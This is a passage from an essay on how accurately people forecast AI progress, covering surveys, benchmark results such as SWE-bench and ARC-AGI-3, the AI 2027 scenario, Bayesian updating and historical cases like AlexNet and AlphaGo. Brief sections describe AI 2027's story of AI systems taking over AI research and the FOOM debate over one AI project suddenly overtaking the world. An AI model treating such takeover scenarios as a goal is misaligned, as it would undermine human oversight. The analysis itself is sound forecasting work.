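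The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

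The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days, which is slower than the slowest of METR's three rates, the one that goes back to 2019. METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, but if the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, METR's middle rate, it would reach nearly 6 hours by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

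The panel's longer forecasts follow the same pattern. The median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the horizon grew at METR's slowest rate from April 2026, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027. The experts were therefore predicting a marked slowdown, and it is too early to say that they were wrong.

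Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance more than experts have. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from a lower starting point, while the experts' rose by 0.20 and the public's hardly changed.

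### A group that was mostly right about benchmarks

Some forecasters were not late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who predicted, about a year ahead, where AI would be at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them, mostly through its newsletter and X posts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

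| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result may be too low. It comes from a single model tested on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

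The FrontierMath result suggests that some forecasters did see the progress coming. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest group expected a score of 40% by the end of the year. More than six months later, with more evidence available, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The AI Digest group came from an audience that expected rapid progress, and in a year of rapid progress such people will look good whether or not they have much skill. Still, their record means that Todd's conclusion about "almost everyone" depends on who is included.

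The forecasters did less well outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

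### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys asking researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists all four. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the median dates from the first three. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) gives the date from the fourth, which took place in December 2024 but whose results came out only in September 2026.

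| Round | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 as the date for the second round. Small corrections to the data and code later moved that date by a year.

Grace and colleagues produce these dates by asking each respondent for three estimates, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates, average the curves and read the median date off the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

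The survey method probably doesn't explain the move from 2060 to 2047, though. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which tends to produce later dates. In 2023 the fixed-year group put HLMI 34 years away, and the other group put it 17 years away. Even 34 years was less than the previous year's combined figure of 37. Recruiting from six conferences and journals instead of two made no notable difference either.

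Low response rates are another worry. In 2024 about 10% of the researchers invited took part, according to Portfolio. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, as reported in the later peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

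The median has moved earlier in every round. Without new evidence, it should drift slightly later, because some of the earliest possible years have passed without HLMI. So researchers evidently saw something that changed their minds, and the largest change came in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. This shows that they now consider their old dates too late, but not that the new dates are more accurate.

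Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less over the same year. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved by one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates could not have moved thirteen years earlier. Even so, researchers expected HLMI much sooner without expecting the individual tasks much sooner, although HLMI requires machines to do every task.

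### Which milestones can be checked

The surveys count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI system to do it within a year, if it chose to try. Researchers in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to three examples:

- building a website that processes payments, from scratch;
- writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician;
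- downloading a language model and refining it for a purpose without help.

The last may already be feasible. RE-Bench includes a problem on refining an older language model, GPT-2, and in 2025 the best AI system beat the human expert standard across the problems it attempted. But RE-Bench supplies some starting code, so it is not quite the same test. Someone would need to decide how secure the payment site has to be and who judges the song.

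Researchers expected that AI would need 19 years from 2023 to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. AI does not look close to that milestone, given the two rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The surveys' dates for mathematics already look much more likely to be too late.

### The date for a famous open problem

One task in the surveys is solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023 the forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024 the median date was about 2054, according to Todd, even though researchers had moved their HLMI forecast five years closer.

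The dates also come in an odd order, with HLMI in 2042 and the mathematics twelve years later. Mathematicians sometimes solve famous problems, so a machine that outperformed them at every part of their work would be expected to do so too. This is not a strict contradiction, because a machine could perhaps do everything people can do and still fail on a problem that had defeated them. Different people may also have answered the two questions, since in 2023 each respondent gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, and only about 250 people answered each one.

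In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

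A Lean proof rules out gaps in the argument, but mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide how important the result is. Todd writes that the Navier–Stokes result has not been formally validated and that validation could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Todd is less cautious about the October results and describes hundreds of important open problems as solved, though for now that claim is based mostly on OpenAI's account of its own work.

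If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the survey's median was about 28 years too late. If it fails, one of the other results might still count, depending on how well known a problem has to be. Todd had given such an achievement a 7% chance by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought the gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea might be larger.

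At least one forecast was too early. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. If the September claim is confirmed, a different model solved one less than a year after his deadline. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt may turn out to have been nearly right.

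### Dates from company leaders

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. The LessWrong writer jessicata keeps a list of AI predictions and evaluates them when they fall due, which provides a rough test of this rule. The table gives some of the leaders' best-known claims about what AI will be able to do.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result |
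|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, "quite likely" | 2027–2028 | Not yet due |
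| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | AGI "probably" developed during the current US presidency | January 2029 | Not yet due |

Amodei's claim about code shows that a false prediction can be close to true. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. jessicata rejected counting lines, since a simple script can produce any number of them, and considered the claim false in the sense that mattered. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. By that count, Amodei's own company was near his figure fourteen months after he spoke. Observer (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding product had said "pretty much 100%" a few months earlier, so even insiders' figures differ.

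Musk's record fits Todd's rule less well. He made a stronger claim, for 2025 or 2026, before the date in his first claim had arrived. I. J. Good similarly kept moving his date, so that it stayed about twenty years away. Multiplying the stated delay by up to three is also of little use when someone makes a new forecast each year.

In eight of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated, the forecaster expected too much from AI. One promised that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. jessicata underestimated progress in one of her own predictions, while Marcus, the sceptic, was right that no system would pass more than four of a set of difficult tasks he had helped to devise. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking results, so this list is no more representative than the published dates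 in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. But it does show that the typical error can change direction when predictions come from social media posts and interviews instead of surveys.

Whether some forecasts came true depends on the standard used. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The longest time horizon METR measured had passed eight hours by February at a 50% success rate, but at an 80% success rate it was still only about three hours in May.

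### AI 2027

In April 2025, five researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people within about two years. The story included enough figures to be checked against actual progress. In February 2026, the researchers estimated that progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their story. Todd reports that they raised this estimate to between 70% and 90% later in the year.

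Pace here means actual progress as a share of the progress the story forecast for the same period. Something due 24 months after the start would take about 37 months at 65% of the forecast pace, and 27 to 34 months at 70 to 90%. The story's timeline was therefore too fast, but much closer than the 2022 mathematics forecasts, which put the Olympiad medal eight or thirteen years away when it took three.

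The group graded its own work, and one of the measures, "uplift", was partly a matter of opinion. Uplift is how much AI speeds up research at AI companies, which nobody can observe directly. One of the forecasters called it an educated guess in a comment on Second Thoughts. Uplift scored low mostly because the group revised its estimate of how large the effect had been in April 2025, at the start of the story, and much less because of slow growth since then.

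*AI 2027* also described the course of events the group considered most likely, which came earlier than its median forecast because delays could be very long but AI could not arrive much sooner. The group's rough median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2028. After the first grading, the researchers moved their dates for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. But their revenue forecast was too low. In their story the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

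### Whether the pattern carries over to HLMI

Scoring forecasts within a year or two favours questions about benchmarks, because their answers become clear quickly. In early 2025, many people hoped that models trained on checkable problems in mathematics and code would also improve at less tidy work. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, it became clear during the year that this was mostly not happening. A benchmark scorecard may therefore measure forecasts about the part of AI that is improving fastest. Epoch AI has the same concern about RE-Bench, whose problems give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of real code.

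The revenue forecasts are some evidence against this objection, because customers decide how much to spend and developers cannot train a model directly on that spending. Solutions to open mathematical problems would be stronger evidence of new ability, if they hold up, although computers can also check proofs. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and economic output have not appeared, which is what he and most other forecasters expected.

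The misses are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others, perhaps because all of them depend on the same general ability. If that ability improves faster than expected, forecasts for every benchmark will be too low together. Suppose there are n forecasts, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. Their average then tells us about as much as this number of independent forecasts:

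n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasts. Increasing the number to fifty raises that only to about 1.4. Todd's own early errors had a shared cause, the faster trend after 2024.

But a single surprise cannot explain all the forecasts since 2021 that were too late. Minerva's result in 2022 came well before the 2024 acceleration, and different groups made the two sets of forecasts. So AI has progressed faster than careful forecasters expected at least twice, both times involving mathematics. This is a reason to move short-range benchmark forecasts earlier, especially those from people who have ignored the existing trend.

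The lateness of recent forecasts is only a weak reason to move a date for HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the questions for 2025. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* and had a median date for AGI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about how well benchmark progress measures the remaining distance to AGI, so a year of correct benchmark forecasts could not settle their disagreement.

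The surveys' dates will also be hard to score for a long time. In 2023 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If that year passes without it, the outcome will be consistent with their estimate, but also with an estimate of 1%.

Even headline dates need careful reading, because they can depend on assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts' median date for AGI is 2050, defining AGI as affordable AI that outperforms the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This date assumes that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057.

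## How much one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to decide how far a breakthrough should move an existing forecast. The size of the move depends on how likely the result would have been if the approach were going to fail, which may have little to do with how impressive the result looks.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a forecaster gives an approach a 20% chance of reaching its goal within ten years. The odds are the chance that it will divided by the chance that it won't: 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Then a team using this approach gives a demonstration. The forecaster estimates how probable the demonstration was if the approach will reach its goal, and how probable it was if the approach won't. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

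new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Demonstration | Probability if it will | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 31% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 3 | 75% |

Demonstration A raises the forecast by only 11 points because, although a successful approach would almost certainly have produced it, an unsuccessful one would have done so half the time. Demonstration B was less likely than A whether or not the approach would succeed, but it is much stronger evidence because approaches that fail hardly ever get that far. Bar-Hillel's objection that a first step may not lead to the goal was in effect a claim that the probability in the third column, the chance that an unsuccessful approach would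 still produce the result, is often high.

A surprising result should change a forecast only if its probability depends on whether the approach will succeed. If the result had a 2% chance either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay the same.

Failures should also move a forecast. If the team had tried demonstration A and failed, the forecast should have dropped to 5%. Before the attempt, there was a 58% chance that the forecast would rise to 31% and a 42% chance that it would fall to 5%, which averages out to the original 20%. So a forecaster who expects the next few results to raise a forecast should already have raised it. If AI researchers expect their median date for HLMI to move earlier again in the next AI Impacts survey, their own expectations imply that their current date is too late.

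### The best of ten tries

People mostly hear about successes. Suppose ten teams independently attempt demonstration A, and the public hears only about the best attempt. At least one team will almost certainly succeed, whether the approach is going to reach its goal (1 − 0.1¹⁰) or not (1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so the forecast stays at 20%.

The full record of the ten attempts would be very informative:

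| Successes in ten attempts | New forecast |
|---|---|
| 7 | 11% |
| 8 | 52% |
| 9 | 91% |

Seven successes out of ten should lower the forecast, because a sound approach would normally produce about nine.

Selection weakens the evidence from Demonstration B less. If B is the best of ten attempts, the forecast still rises to 38%, though a single planned attempt would justify 75%. Selection can happen without dishonesty, because laboratories seldom publish what didn't work and journalists rarely write about it.

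### What makes a result informative

A prediction helps because it fixes the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the outcome. Afterwards, someone can usually find a measure on which a new system looks remarkable.

It also matters whether the team built the method for the test. The Georgetown translation program had rules chosen to suit its sentences, so it would have worked on them whether or not the approach could be extended. A Google DeepMind program learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, points out that DeepMind did not adapt it to each game. If a method succeeds without special knowledge of a task, the reasons it succeeded are more likely to apply to other tasks.

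Repeating the result on new tasks adds evidence only to the extent that the new tasks differ from the original ones. Two independent demonstrations like A would raise the forecast from 20% to 45%. But if any system that passes the first test is bound to pass the second, the second adds no evidence.

Finally, someone has to exclude rival explanations, and even an unlikely one can do a lot of damage. Take demonstration B, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the system had seen the answers beforehand and would have passed regardless. The two probabilities become:

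- if the approach will reach its goal: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68
- if it won't: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 2.8, which lowers the new forecast from 75% to 41%. This kind of doubt weakens strong evidence most, because the evidence was strong only if a failing approach had little chance of producing a successful result.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same ARC-AGI-3 puzzles on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so the model can keep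 using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figure of 99.9% was the best of six runs at different settings. Reporting the best run made little difference, since the lowest was 96.7%. The harness affected the result far more than the amount of reasoning did.

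Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra improved on Sol by 55 points, which is still a very large gain but smaller than the 92 points implied by the news reports.

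Sol's low score was misleading too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Anyone who had concluded from the low score that such models could barely learn an unfamiliar game was relying on a result that partly reflected how much the harness let Sol remember.

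Both scores reflect the test setup as well as the model's ability. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its settings are closer to how people use its products. The Standard harness is better for estimating a rate of progress because it keeps the conditions the same.

In the same tests, Astra with the Provider Adapter also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had thought that AI systems might need many more actions than people, even on puzzles they solved. The result is fairly good evidence because it contradicts what the test's designers had expected. They still don't claim that Astra is AGI, since the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

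### Flawed tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers fixed in real open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, then proposes a change. The change counts as working if it passes tests that the model can't see.

In February 2026, OpenAI checked 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these had serious flaws. The tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected many correct solutions.

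That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, therefore left little room for real improvement, and even a perfect programmer might not have reached the 88% that the AI Digest forecasters had expected. The flawed problems were part of the reason scores had risen by only six points in six months, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in the models.

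Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a feature that was added only in a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken ones. The models surely improved a great deal in those eight months,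 but it is hard to say by how much.

### AlexNet

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

How far ahead of the trend this result was depends on the scale. It was three years ahead if the error rate had been falling in a straight line, four if the logarithm of the error rate had been, and six if one divided by the error rate had been rising in a straight line. AI Impacts could not tell which scale was right because the contest had run only twice before, so there was only one earlier yearly change to go on.

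Even in 2012, there were some good reasons to give AlexNet's result weight in a forecast. Its rivals had done much worse on the same images, in a test set by the competition's organisers. The network had also learned from examples which features of an image mattered, whereas researchers had usually designed those features by hand. That was a reason to think the method might work on things other than photographs.

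Many researchers had also doubted the value of one of AlexNet's main ingredients, large amounts of data. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, recalled that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how she worked on the huge collection of images for more than two years despite discouraging feedback. AlexNet's result was improbable on the view most of the field held, so it is more like demonstration B than A.

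But the success could have been peculiar to labelling photographs, a task with an unusually large supply of labelled examples, and the contest alone couldn't rule this out. Evidence against this came over the next few years, as researchers used similar networks for other tasks. DeepMind used them for Atari games and then for the board game Go. On ImageNet itself, such networks had beaten a careful human by 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* puts the error rate of the better of the people tested at 5.1%.

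A reasonable observer in 2012 might therefore have raised their forecast for neural networks moderately, then raised it further each time the networks succeeded at a new task. The size of the first jump was a poor guide to its importance, because a lead of three to six years is not exceptional, but the method turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind announced in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion 5–0. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. The program used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. It first learned from a large database of human games, then improved by playing against itself.

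The January announcement contained most of the news. Just before the March match, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. However dramatic it is, an outcome with a 65% chance shouldn't change anyone's forecast very much.

The win revived a 2008 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one insight into system design could give its owner an enormous lead. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised parts, which companies would trade.

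In his 2016 article, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo fitted his account because DeepMind had jumped ahead of everyone else without, as far as he knew, using parts from the companies that already sold Go programs. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a warning that the defeat had undermined some of the article, which he had written while AlphaGo was winning.

A new version, AlphaGo Zero, seemed to help Yudkowsky's case in October 2017. It had a simpler design and learned without any human games, yet it reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017) stressed in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it played better without any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. He took Hanson to have argued that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent such rapid gains. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and had lost money betting that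 it would improve more slowly.

Hanson used his blog, Overcoming Bias, to reply to the 2016 claims. He accepted that a single innovation can make a big difference to one product, but argued that this is rare and that most value comes from many small improvements. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, he called it another simple, general tool of the kind computer science had been producing for decades. He had argued that matching people across the whole economy would take complicated combinations of such tools, not that people had already found them all.

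In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how likely AlphaGo Zero was if Hanson was right. Suppose it had a 20% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 5% chance if Hanson was. An observer who first thought the two views equally likely should then put 80% on Yudkowsky's. If the chance on Hanson's view was 15% instead, the observer should put only 57% on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's lost bet does not settle the disagreement, because a result can be unlikely on both views and still favour one of them. Neither man had written down the probabilities beforehand, so each could choose them after he knew the result.

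Other people questioned whether success at Go was much evidence about general intelligence. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from early 2016, objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning proved too much, since people could have made the same case when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Another commenter replied that the brain uses similar circuits for vision and most other thinking, so a method that worked for both images and Go might work for nearly everything.

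In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people had invested extremely little in Go before DeepMind did. If so, the jump may have been fast because a rich company took on a neglected problem, and progress might be less sudden on problems that already attract a lot of money.

AlphaGo's method did spread, but first to the tasks that most resembled Go. By the end of 2017, DeepMind had used it to master chess and shogi, which shared the features of Go that the sceptics had pointed to. The general systems of the 2020s came mostly from models trained on text. Reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo's self-play, became central to those systems only around 2024, and then mainly for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

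People still disagree about who won the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that events had gone even further in his direction than he had expected, because general systems needed so little complexity and improved so quickly with more computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews predictions both men made during the debate and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Its author thinks a fair verdict could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on which topics matter most.

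### How often technologies jump

Part of the dispute was about how often technology advances in large steps, which people can count. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such steps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps.

AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as progress far ahead of what the past trend predicted, and measured it in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of more than ten years, and called them large if they were at least 100 years. It called a discontinuity robust if the past trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation, which the researchers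 decided by judgement.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Jumps of 100 years or more | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, and the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables;
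- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile;
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

A jump on one measure can be steady progress on another. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone following the speed and range of rockets could likewise have predicted the missile's jump. The first telegraph cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner.

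The number of jumps also depended on the choice of measure. The 16 trends in features of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. On six measures closer to a product's main purpose, AI Impacts found only two jumps, neither large. This is a reason for caution about AI benchmarks, which often test one feature of what people want from a system.

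Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change came at about the same time as a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but she called this a quick observation that someone should check.

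The figure of 14 out of 15 shows that when growth changed sharply, there was usually a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know instead how often jumps lead to faster growth. That could be much less common, since there were 88 jumps and most shared a trend with others. After some jumps, progress stopped for a long time. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly 4,000 years. The Great Eastern lost money, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

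AI Impacts asked for suggestions and looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it presents its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The 12 trends with a large, robust jump are 32% of the sample, but the share among all technologies is probably much lower. The researchers also covered some trends for only short periods, which could have hidden other jumps, and they expected to find more small errors in the data.

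*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate look at 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to show big jumps, and the author guessed that about a third of those would count as large and robust on closer study. That would be 4 out of 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high.

Only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends were about AI: the ImageNet error rate and the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one in 2008, only four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the graph.

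## Whether anyone can tell in advance which approach will succeed

Chess programs improved smoothly while programmers changed their methods and hardware. Anyone who extended the trend could have forecast the programs' strength well without knowing where the next gain would come from. It is usually harder to forecast which approach will reach a goal than to forecast that the field will reach it.

Suppose researchers are trying 20 approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching the same goal. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

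1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

A forecaster can therefore expect the field to succeed while giving each approach only a 5% chance of success. If all the approaches depend on the same missing idea, the field's chance of success is lower, and could be as low as 5%.

### Why the route is harder to forecast

The payoffs from research are very uneven, so a judge who dismisses 99 poor ideas and the one that matters is right 99% of the time but misses nearly all the value.

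An approach may also have to wait for hardware or data. Suppose a method needs a million times more computing power than researchers can afford, and the amount they can afford doubles every two years. A million is about 20 doublings, so the method won't work for about 40 years. Tests during most of that time will fail whether or not the method is sound, so by Bayes' rule those failures should hardly change a forecast of whether it will eventually work.

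Forecasts can also help bring about their own outcomes, because people give money and staff to the approaches they believe in. Those approaches then produce results, which attract more money. An abandoned approach produces nothing, which looks like confirmation that people were right to abandon it.

### The perceptron and what its critics proved

Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described a machine called the perceptron, in which light-sensitive points were wired at random to a layer of detectors. Each detector that fired added its weight to the total for one answer or another, and the machine gave the answer with the larger total. During training, the experimenter forced the right answer, and the detectors that had contributed to it gained weight, while the wiring stayed the same.

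Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 detectors for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would recognise a new square or circle 85% of the time. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed his main predictions. In principle, he wrote, the perceptron could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. A machine that translated speech was one stage further off, and automatic pilots and robot space explorers might come later. But he expected no practical applications soon, and said the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

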